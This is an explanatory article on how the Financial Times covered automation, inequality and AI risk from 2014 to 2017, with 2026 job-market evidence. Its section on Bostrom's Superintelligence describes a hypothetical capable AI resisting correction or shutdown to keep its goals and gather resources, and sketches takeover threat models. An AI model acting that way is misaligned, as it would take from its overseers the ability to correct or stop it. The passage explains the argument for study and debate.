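# The Financial Times on automation and AI risk, 2014 to 2017

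## What did the Financial Times publish about AI between 2014 and 2017?

The Financial Times (FT) is a London daily newspaper covering business, finance and economics. Between 2014 and 2017, its writers followed two debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do things that otherwise require human intelligence. Economists debated whether machines would take people's jobs, and who would end up richer or poorer if they did. Philosophers and computer scientists debated whether machines could one day become capable enough to threaten humanity.

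The Financial Times first appeared in January 1888. It favours free trade, free markets and liberal democracy. Its readers tend to be professionals who know something about finance, and many of those who read its coverage of robots were in a position to buy them. In 2014 its circulation rose by 10 per cent to almost 720,000, including almost 504,000 digital subscriptions, according to Fox Business' *Pearson Agrees to Sell Financial Times to Nikkei*. By the following summer the total was 737,000, according to the sale announcement reproduced in FIPP's *Pearson to sell FT Group to Nikkei*.

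The FT changed owners in the middle of the period. Pearson, a British publishing company, had owned it since 1957, and in July 2015 agreed to sell the FT Group for £844 million to Nikkei, the Japanese publisher of the business daily of the same name. DW's *Japan's Nikkei to buy Financial Times* (2015) quoted Lionel Barber, the FT's editor, telling staff that this was no "shotgun marriage". Pearson (2015) announced the completion of the sale on 30 November. The early 2014 articles on jobs therefore appeared under Pearson, and the 2016 coverage of computer Go under Nikkei. Nothing in the surviving articles suggests that the sale affected what the paper printed about AI, though there are too few of them to test this.

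### AI at the start of 2014

The best-known AI programs of the time each did one narrow task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by calculating huge numbers of possible moves. In 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat the best human players of the American quiz show Jeopardy. The FT reviewed both victories in a March 2016 analysis, reposted by the Chinese site Kekenet, and judged that Deep Blue's had done little to advance the uses of AI. More recent systems relied on deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons (simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) search large amounts of data for patterns.

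DeepMind, a London company, was working on systems of this newer type. Google bought it at the start of 2014 for £400 million, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a BBC piece about the company's founder. DeepMind's program learned to play old Atari arcade games such as Space Invaders. It played very badly at first, but after a few hours it hit its targets with great accuracy.

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at Go, an ancient board game with far too many possible moves for a computer to calculate. Until then, programs had needed a handicap against professionals, usually extra stones on the board before play began. According to the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo's China showdown*, this was the first time a computer had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

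### Two debates and their books

The debate on jobs is about automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. At the start of 2014 its central text was a new book, *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The title is their name for the period in which machines replace and multiply mental work, as earlier machines did physical work. They also made their case in the FT. In *Robots will stay in the back seat in the second machine age*, McAfee and Brynjolfsson (2014) opened with the pessimism about jobs and pay that advances such as automatic transcription and translation had encouraged. The article's summary line was about the new skills that workers would need.

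The FT was one of several outlets to report the claim that robots are destroying jobs while making the rich richer and the poor poorer. *Our Work Here Is Done*, a collection of essays on the robot economy, called this claim the "Robot Hypothesis". Its introduction said the claim had appeared within a year in the FT and the New York Times, on the cover of The Economist, and on the television programmes Newsnight and 60 Minutes.

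*Superintelligence*, the book behind the debate about AI risk, came out on 3 July 2014. Its author, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the word to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom treats superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future prospects. He uses the term "control problem" for the task of ensuring that a machine more capable than people does what people want.

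These are different arguments and need different evidence. An economist who worries about automation can point to wages, employment and productivity, and expects trouble within a working lifetime. Bostrom writes about an event that has never happened and whose date nobody knows, and the case for preparing rests on how much would be lost. Both debates involve human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine able to do most human work at least as well as a typical person. Such a machine would be close to the end point of automation, and people who fear superintelligence see it as a likely step towards what they fear.

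### Who wrote what, and in whose name

The FT, like other British papers, gives its own view in leaders, which are unsigned editorials, but it also prints many opinions it doesn't necessarily share. Its newsroom is independent of its editorial board, so reporters don't have to agree with the leaders. It would be a mistake to write that "the FT warned" of something when the warning came from a columnist, and a worse one when it came from someone a reporter quoted.

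Martin Wolf, the paper's chief economics commentator, wrote two signed columns on *The Second Machine Age* in February 2014. He gave his own views in them and asked who would own the gains from intelligent machines. In their guest article, McAfee and Brynjolfsson made the case for a book they had just published, and printing it did not mean the newspaper endorsed their argument.

Clive Cookson, the Financial Times science editor, reviewed *Superintelligence*. A 2021 copy of Wikipedia's account of the book gives his verdict but not his description of its argument. He complained that the prose was opaque, and agreed that society should start thinking about the risk now.

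News reports are supposed to leave out the writer's opinion and tell readers what happened and what those involved said about it. Tim Bradshaw, a technology reporter, covered the January 2015 open letter on AI research this way. The March 2016 piece on AlphaGo is a news analysis, a looser form in which the writer also explains what an event means and how seriously to take it.

In an interview, the guest makes most of the claims, while the writer chooses the questions and the frame. Murad Ahmed, the European technology correspondent, interviewed Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for *Lunch with the FT*, the Financial Times' series of interviews over a meal, and asked whether his work would lead to human extinction. Ahmed later presented a short FT video on AlphaGo, *Google DeepMind's victory for AI*. John Thornhill, the innovation editor, visited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for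 *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* (2016). That article also includes the views of several other people, including an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's who would not rank superintelligence among the ten greatest threats to humanity.

### The articles that survive

The FT has limited free reading on its website since 2007, and in 2015 it switched to a month of free access followed by a subscription. Most of the original articles are behind that paywall. Only some reprints, blog quotations and lists are free to read.

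Wolf's columns are the best preserved because The Irish Times reprinted them. It ran the earlier column under a different headline, but Naked Capitalism's *Martin Wolf Sounds Cautionary Note on Rise of Robots* (2014) gives the FT's headline, "If robots divide, they will conquer". The exact date is less certain, but the column had appeared by 5 February, when the Brazilian newspaper Valor Econômico ran a Portuguese translation, *As tecnologias inteligentes* (2014). The Irish Times reprinted the later column under its original title, *Enslave the robots and free the poor*, and a list on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) dates it to 11 February 2014.

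Other sources give less detail. The blog Fabius Maximus (2014) cited an article by Tim Harford on 6 January 2014, so the FT may have printed it in the last days of 2013. A post about development in Latin America, *…and technology makes concern for inequality even more significant* (2014), quoted three sentences from an FT article without giving its author or title. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) lists press coverage of AlphaGo's match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol.

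| Date | Author and title | Kind of article | Text openly available |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 January 2014 | Tim Harford, "The robots are coming and will terminate your jobs" | Signed article | Headline only (Fabius Maximus) |
| 21 January 2014 | McAfee and Brynjolfsson, "Robots will stay in the back seat in the second machine age" | Guest article | Excerpt |
| By 5 February 2014 | Martin Wolf, "If robots divide, they will conquer" | Signed column | Full text (The Irish Times) |
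| 10 February 2014 | Author not given, "Is your job safe in the second machine age?" | Not given | Headline only (Future of Humanity Institute) |
| 11 February 2014 | Martin Wolf, "Enslave the robots and free the poor" | Signed column | Full text (The Irish Times) |
| By 4 March 2014 | Author and title not given; on robots, AI and jobs | Not given | Excerpt (blog post of 4 March) |
| 2014 | Clive Cookson, review of *Superintelligence* | Book review | Excerpt (Wikipedia copy) |
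| 2015 | Murad Ahmed, "Lunch with the FT: Demis Hassabis" | Interview | Full text (Financial Times, on a Greek site) |
| 10 March 2016 | Unsigned, "Today a board game; tomorrow the world" | Leader | Headline only (British Go Association) |
| 11 March 2016 | No byline in the copy; probably "DeepMind's Go victory could herald step change in AI" | News analysis | Full text (Kekenet) |
| 14 July 2016 | John Thornhill, "Artificial intelligence: can we control it?" | Interview | Full text (Thornhill) |

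These eleven articles from thirty months are a small fraction of what the FT printed. The British Go Association's list alone has nineteen FT entries between 27 January and 25 March 2016, all connected with AlphaGo, although one headline appears twice and some others look like the print and online versions of the same piece. Robohub's *Rise of the robots is sparking an investment boom* includes one more FT headline, without an author or a date. The table has no entry for 2017, but this does not show how much the paper published on AI that year.

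The surviving articles are also a biased sample, because somebody outside the FT had a reason to keep each one. The Future of Humanity Institute kept Thornhill's article about its director, Go players kept headlines about Go, and a blogger interested in inequality kept a passage on that subject. Fewer people had a reason to keep routine company news. The cluster of articles on jobs in the first ten weeks of 2014 may reflect the publication of *The Second Machine Age* or just who was saving articles that winter.

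The surviving texts are good evidence of what Wolf, Ahmed and Thornhill wrote, and of the range of opinion the FT was willing to print. They aren't enough to establish how often the paper's coverage was alarmed or reassuring, or whether its tone changed. They are weakest as evidence of the paper's own position, because only the seven-word headline of its 10 March 2016 editorial survives.

### Counts of press coverage

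A content analysis, in which researchers collect a large set of articles and classify each by fixed rules, could fill some of these gaps. No scholar seems to have published one devoted to the FT's AI coverage. The nearest thing is a collection of European newspaper articles on digitalisation and work, which includes 191 from the FT, 264 from the Guardian and Observer, 245 from the Telegraph titles and 181 from the Independent titles. These are sample sizes and don't measure how much worry the articles expressed.

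*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines the tone of AI coverage in the New York Times over thirty years. Paid raters scored each article's attitude, and the researchers counted an average above 3 as optimistic and one below 3 as pessimistic. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The FT's writers therefore took up these subjects while AI coverage was growing fast elsewhere, and articles about disaster were not typical of at least one comparable paper. It is unknown whether the FT had the same balance.

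*Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* used software to sort critical press articles and found two separate sets of criticisms. One concerns bias, surveillance and censorship in the algorithms of everyday computing, and the other concerns robots and AI. Nearly all the FT articles in the table belong to the second set, though Thornhill's interview also touches on privacy and surveillance.

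The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Most articles followed industry's concerns, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. Ahmed's lunch with Hassabis and the AlphaGo analysis mostly fit that description. Wolf's columns are an exception, since they start from a book by two academics and finish with tax, property rights and a basic income.

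## What did Martin Wolf and others in the paper say about robots and jobs?

Wolf's two columns from February 2014 contain the fullest surviving argument about automation from the FT in these years. In the first he asked how much intelligent machines were changing the economy, and in the second what governments should do about it. Other contributors disagreed with him about education, and Tim Harford, an economist and FT columnist, came to doubt that robots were taking many jobs.

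### Computing power and productivity

"If robots divide, they will conquer", which The Irish Times reprinted, is mostly about *The Second Machine Age*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee. They start from Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip had doubled at least every two years for half a century. They compare this to the story of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The last square of the first half holds about 2 billion grains, and the last square of the board about 9 billion billion. They thought computing was entering the second half of the board, which would explain why machines were suddenly managing tasks that had seemed out of reach a few years earlier.

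Wolf argued that if machines do more of the work, each hour of human work should yield more output. But growth in US output per hour had slowed after a surge in the 1990s and early 2000s, and other large rich economies had done worse. He cited the economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that information technology was everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

One explanation is that people had overhyped the technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee prefer the explanation that the statistics miss much of the benefit. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for things and leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what it costs them. In an invented example, a family values an encyclopedia at £200 a year and pays £50 for it. If Wikipedia replaces it, the family gains £50 and measured spending falls by £50. Wolf's example was the iPhone,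 which nobody could buy at any price before June 2007. He thought it "quite plausible" that digital products had raised welfare by far more than the official figures showed.

This reasonably explains why living standards might have grown faster than GDP, but it does less to explain why robots had so little effect on measured productivity in industries whose output is easy to count. If 80 workers and some robots make as many cars as 100 workers used to, output per worker rises by a quarter, and that rise should appear in the statistics.

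Harford (2015), in *The myth of the robot job-ocalypse*, used productivity growth to test whether robots were taking over jobs. US labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, and the result was mass affluence. Growth had been disappointing since then, apart from a revival in the late 1990s. He also cited the economist David Autor's finding that US private investment in computers and software had been falling almost continuously for 15 years, which would be surprising if robots were taking over. Harford had been gloomier in "The robots are coming and will terminate your jobs", which Fabius Maximus dates to 27 September 2013. That article suggested that some people who were fit and willing to work might one day have "no economic value as employees".

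The productivity test is a good check on the claim that robots had already caused mass unemployment, but a weaker one on the claim that they had made some people poorer, because workers who lose good jobs and move into less productive ones pull average productivity back down. Harford accepted that automation had reduced the number of jobs in the middle of the job market, and that robots might cause unemployment later.

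### Technology and inequality

Wolf worried more about who would gain than about the number of jobs. Median incomes had stagnated, and in 2012 the top 1 per cent of Americans earned 22 per cent of all income, more than double their share in the 1980s. He feared that the rich would become indifferent to everyone else, and that a vast inequality of power would make a mockery of democratic citizenship.

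Wolf wrote that information technology must have caused some of this, but in the later column, "Enslave the robots and free the poor", he reported an objection from Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute in Washington. Mishel attributed two-thirds of the increase in top incomes to executive pay and the financial sector. Wolf agreed that technology was only one factor so far. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* reports another of Mishel's arguments, that the changes in the US job market since the 1970s did not happen when they should have if robots were to blame. His two-thirds figure, however, is about top incomes and doesn't explain why pay in the middle stagnated.

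Harford made a related point about power in March 2015, replying to Isaacson's *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced* (2015), a version of which ran in the FT. Isaacson had argued that those who expected the industrial revolution to cause unemployment were wrong. Harford's reply, summarised in The Browser's list of recommended articles, *Luddites, Pseudoscience, Ikea, American Hispanics, Leadership, Terry Pratchett* (2015), was that the Luddites were skilled textile workers who correctly foresaw that factory owners would use machines to replace them with less skilled labour. They could be right about their own bargaining power even if total employment rose.

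### What "47 per cent of jobs" means

For evidence about the future, Wolf used an estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk from automation. The estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, and its meaning depends on their method.

They started with a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities required in 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each either 1 or 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then took nine scores for each occupation for things machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. An algorithm learned how the labels varied with the scores, and used this to give all 702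 occupations a probability of "computerisation". Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47 per cent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent were in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

To check the algorithm, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this only shows that the algorithm could reproduce the researchers' opinions, which nobody could check because the jobs had not yet disappeared.

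Frey and Osborne asked how many of the jobs that existed in 2010 could technically be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not ask whether replacing the workers would be worth the money or try to predict which new jobs would appear, so their 47 per cent is not a forecast of unemployment. Wolf correctly reported the figure as a share of jobs at risk, but he left out these qualifications.

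In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9 per cent of jobs in the United States could be automated. The average was the same across 21 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. They objected to Frey and Osborne's approach because machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Only 4 per cent of retail salespeople do, though Frey and Osborne gave them a 92 per cent chance of automation.

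Arntz and her colleagues used a survey of individual workers. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with what people did at work, their education and other characteristics, then calculated a new probability for each person. Most of the extreme values moved towards the middle, and far fewer people remained above 70 per cent.

The lower estimate is more believable as a count of jobs that machines could take over entirely. But it depends on the same 70 hand-made labels and is sensitive to the cut-off. A worker whose probability falls from 90 to 65 per cent drops out of the count, though most people would still call that a risky job. Some of the fall may come from the method, since predictions of this kind tend to bunch around the average.

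### Could better machines make later generations poorer?

Wolf also discussed the possibility of an economy in which machines improve and almost everybody ends up worse off, which Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) described in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*.

Everyone in their model lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half of what they earn, putting the money into skills and machines. When they are old, they live on the income from both. Machines can replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more valuable. In the worked example, output is Q = 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, where S is the stock of skills and N = L + uM. L is unskilled labour, M is the number of machines, and u is how much work each machine does. (Sachs and Kotlikoff give both exponents as 0.5, but their results only follow with 0.6 and 0.4.)

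They then let u jump unexpectedly from 1 to 10. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines and skills in use | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those starting work | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

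At first output almost triples. The old receive a windfall because they own all the machines and skills, while the wage of the young halves because they now compete with much better machines. The young can therefore pass on only half as much capital as before, about 1.27 instead of 2.53. The next generation starts work with fewer machines and fewer skills in the economy, so it earns and saves even less. In the long run the economy produces more than it did originally, but each new generation has a worse life than people had before the improvement.

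Wolf called this argument "ingenious" but thought three other dangers more plausible. Many workers might lose their jobs at once, unskilled wages might fall below an acceptable minimum, and incomes might become far more unequal. He gave no detailed reason, but these dangers may be more plausible because they need only the first step of the model, in which machines push down the wages of the people they replace. Permanent decline also requires that machines be close substitutes for unskilled workers (in the example they are perfect substitutes), that the young do nearly all the saving, and that the government do nothing. In a follow-up paper, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that large improvements in robots could leave later generations better off even where small ones harmed them.

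### Education

McAfee and Brynjolfsson had given FT readers a more hopeful answer three weeks earlier. In the early twentieth century, they wrote, John Maynard Keynes and others expected electricity and the internal combustion engine to cause unemployment. Instead, employers wanted more workers for mental work, and countries that invested in schools produced them. Those workers earned good wages and spent them, and a large middle class emerged after the war. McAfee and Brynjolfsson wanted to repeat this with different skills, because computers were already good at remembering facts and following instructions. They thought people would still be needed to invent things, start businesses, comfort sick children and repair furnaces.

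Wolf replied that education "is not a magic wand". He said that nobody knows what skills employers will want in thirty years, and that if Frey and Osborne were right, it might already be too late for many people over 18. Even if demand for creative and highly skilled work grew enough, which he doubted, he thought it was a fantasy that everyone could do such work. The point about over-18s is much weaker if the share of jobs at risk is nearer 9 per cent than 47, but the other two points don't depend on either estimate.

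Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur, went further in *Rise of the Robots*, his 2015 book about a future with too few jobs. Edward Luce, who reviewed it for the FT, found it "well researched and disturbingly persuasive", according to MoneyWeek's *Rise of the Robots*. In the review's opening paragraph, quoted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2015), he mentioned that a third of Americans with science and engineering degrees were in jobs that did not require them.

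In November 2015 Ford won the £30,000 Business Book of the Year award, which the FT runs with the consultancy McKinsey. In his speech, quoted in McKinsey's *Robots and risk at the Business Book of the Year awards* (2015), he said that more training might not be the solution. Lionel Barber, the FT's editor, who chaired the judges, said they "didn't agree with all of the conclusions" but were unanimous about the winner. He didn't say which conclusions he meant, so the prize doesn't show that the newspaper endorsed Ford's main remedy, a basic income guarantee.

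### Who should get the gains?

Wolf also wanted a basic income, a regular payment to every adult, and public funding for education and training at any age. He defended leisure too, arguing that the rich had long been idle at the expense of the "toiling masses" and that intelligent machines could let many more people live idly without exploiting anyone.

To pay for this, he proposed taxing pollution and rents. In economics, a rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what the owner would need to be paid to supply it. He had in mind land and, above all, intellectual property such as patents and copyrights. He argued that because the state creates and enforces these rights, it could automatically take a share of the income from them. Wolf gave no rates or sums. Paying £5,000 a year to 50 million adults, for example, would cost £250 billion, and it isn't clear that his taxes would raise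 close to that much.

Wolf also wanted governments to make sure that demand grew along with what machines could produce. He began the column with Walter Reuther, the American car workers' leader. When Reuther was asked in 1955 how he would collect union dues from robots, he asked how the company would get them to buy Fords. Bank Underground's *Fish and microchips* (2016), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, gives a partial answer. Somebody owns the robots and will either spend the income or save it, and the financial system can lend the savings to people who will invest them. Wolf worried that this doesn't always happen, and cited the previous seven years, which included the financial crisis and a weak recovery.

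All these proposals rested on his claim that "technology itself does not dictate the outcomes", because economic and political institutions do. Another version of Sachs and Kotlikoff's example illustrates this. In it, the government takes some of the machines from the lucky older generation and pays most of the income from them to the young. The machines are just as good as before, but long-run wellbeing rises to 16.40 instead of falling to 4.58, and the older generation still gains. The example leaves out politics, however. If machines create the inequality of power that Wolf feared, the winners may be able to block the reforms.

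The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *On the rise of the robots* that consumers get 97 per cent of the benefit from innovation and entrepreneurs only 3 per cent, so there is little reason to tax entrepreneurs heavily. Innovators may well keep little on average, because competitors copy them. But consumers share that 97 per cent very unevenly, and cheaper goods may not compensate somebody who has lost a salary. And Wolf was proposing to tax rents, which persist where competition is weak. His example was the gap between what Google's search algorithm cost to develop and what it is worth.

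The Institute also expected robot ownership to spread, since people would make robots at home from free designs. If so, there would be little intellectual property income to tax, and Wolf's levy would do little harm but raise little money. Finally, the Institute argued that capital loses value as it becomes more productive, as farmland did after mechanisation in the 1920s and 1930s. This can happen but doesn't have to, since in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example the income from each machine roughly quadruples. Farmland in those decades is also a poor test, because the Depression lowered prices at the same time.

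The best objection to Wolf is that taking a large state share of the income from intellectual property would discourage invention. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues favoured careful redistribution over "blunt policies" such as limiting intellectual property rights. A state share would leave those rights in place, but a large one would reduce the incentive to invent in much the same way as limiting them.

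### The robot tax

In 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that replace workers. He reasoned that a robot doing the same work as a person should be taxed "at a similar level", as quoted in Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017). European Union lawmakers had voted down a similar idea earlier that year.

In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, Summers (2017) disagreed with the idea of taxing robots. The copy on his website, dated 5 March, doesn't include a newspaper's name, though its British spelling is consistent with the FT. Summers saw no reason to tax robots but not word processors, boarding-pass kiosks or vaccines, which also destroy jobs. He argued that new machines often improve quality as well as save labour, and that innovators keep so little of the benefit that there is as much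 of a case for subsidies as for taxes. His main objection was that a robot tax would shrink the economy. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, he thought it better to build them and use taxes and transfers to protect displaced workers.

That last argument is compatible with Wolf's columns, since Wolf wanted to tax rents and pollution, not the use of machines. Wolf and Summers differed about what to do with the money. Summers preferred retraining, wage subsidies, infrastructure and perhaps public jobs to a basic income. Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017), a round-up of the debate, included the option of spreading income from capital more widely, which was closer to Wolf's proposal.

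### The forecasts in 2026

The best current evidence comes partly from Brynjolfsson himself. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

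Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are largest where people use AI to replace human tasks.

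Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The divergence began partly before ChatGPT, shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in their data than in national surveys. Olson (2026) also reports in *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI exposure and employment up to August 2025. But the gap is hard to dismiss, and it has kept widening since July 2025, when it was 15 per cent.

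The FT's writers were right to avoid predicting imminent mass unemployment, but the evidence they used pointed to the wrong workers. Wolf quoted Frey and Osborne's prediction that computers would mainly replace low-skilled, low-wage labour, but the exposed occupations now include software development. McAfee and Brynjolfsson's faith in education also looks shakier, since AI seems to be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that schools and universities teach. Naked Capitalism's February 2014 post on Wolf came closer. It suggested that automation most threatened the young, by replacing entry-level work such as legal research and routine coding. The gap between younger and older workers also resembles the start of Sachs and Kotlikoff's story, though so far it has appeared in hiring and not in base pay.

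In July 2026 Brynjolfsson and three colleagues released *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement signed by more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include large-scale job displacement. Nearly 2,000 people had signed by the time Axios published *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. One of them was Reid Hoffman, a judge for the prize that Ford had won.

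The statement is short and vague enough for economists who disagree about jobs to sign it. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on employment. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

In his 2014 guest article, Brynjolfsson mainly wanted to prepare workers for the machines. He now also wants to guide AI so that it complements people instead of imitating them. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, answered that AI companies were already steering the technology towards machines that displace people from meaningful work.

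## How did the paper present warnings that AI could threaten humanity?

Most of the warnings in the FT drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A reader can accept some parts of the book's argument without accepting the rest.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts from the possibility that somebody will build human-level machine intelligence. In *Superintelligence* he concedes that people have expected such machines to be about twenty years away since the 1940s. He thinks this shows that the problem is harder than the pioneers believed, but he leaves open how much harder.

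He then argues that machines would probably go beyond the human level, for a reason the mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book for the journal Futures, that Bostrom treats the speed of a machine's improvement as the effort put into it divided by the difficulty. While people do the work, effort doesn't depend much on how capable the machine is. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine does most of the work on itself, and effort grows with its ability. Suppose effort is proportional to ability. If the difficulty stays constant, ability I follows dI/dt = kI and doubles at regular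 intervals. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growth in effort, and ability grows in a straight line. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

Several critics doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit machine intelligence, as it may limit human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so he couldn't see how one project could outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, another researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve much faster when people spend more on them.

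A very capable machine is dangerous only if it pursues the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. In Brundage's example, an agent as intelligent as Einstein could logically want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. But machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals, because staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gathering resources help with almost anything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it would give such a machine a reason to resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off.

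It is also hard to write down a goal that is safe to pursue without limit. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, suggested that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

Bostrom's own example of a bad instruction came from finance. On 6 May 2010, a large seller's program sold futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the seller's program sell even faster. The market had lost a trillion dollars at its lowest point, but it soon recovered most of that after an automatic halt. Bostrom stressed that these programs were not very intelligent and that superintelligence would be a different kind of threat, but they had kept following a seemingly sensible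 instruction when it no longer made sense.

Bengio's and Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt that one machine could suddenly take over. They are much weaker against the argument about goals, which applies to any system capable enough to do damage, however slowly people developed it.

Judging by the verdict that survives from his FT review, Clive Cookson accepted only a modest version of the case. He wanted society to start thinking about the risk, which does not require expecting an intelligence explosion. He also complained about the prose, but Brundage, writing for academics, praised the book as clear and rigorous.

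### Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made the conclusion of *Superintelligence* famous. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and brought up *The Terminator*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In August he recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

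Musk's best-known warning came on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. He was answering a question from the audience (Live Science, *Elon Musk*). If he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, he said, it was probably AI. He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He then compared AI researchers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Musk advised, has the fuller quotation. The demon comparison made headlines, including Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

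In July 2017, Musk repeated this message at a meeting of American state governors and urged them to regulate AI before it did serious harm.

The FT articles that are free to read include no news report of Musk's tweet, his MIT remarks or his speech to the governors. Thornhill quoted the tweet two years later in his profile of Bostrom, and described Musk as "an active investor in AI research".

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a warning to the FT directly, and more of that warning survives. Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* is an undated excerpt from what appears to be the FT's own report. Hawking said AI could become "a real danger in the not-too-distant future" if it learned to design improvements to itself, which is Good's argument. He also wanted people to settle other planets because he thought a technological catastrophe was almost certain eventually.

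The reporter called these predictions "dire" and added that several Silicon Valley tycoons had recently given similar warnings about AI "even as many have piled more money into it". Their investments were useful context for the FT's readers but don't show that the tycoons were insincere, since someone who expects AI to arrive anyway may want both a share of the profits and some influence over how it is built.

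### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and campaign group founded in 2014, organised the meeting. It invited no journalists so that participants could speak freely, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

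FLI published an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduces the text and reports over 70 signatories at that point. They included all three founders of DeepMind, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, the president of the main professional association for AI researchers, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed too. The text therefore had to suit both people who were building AI and people who feared it.

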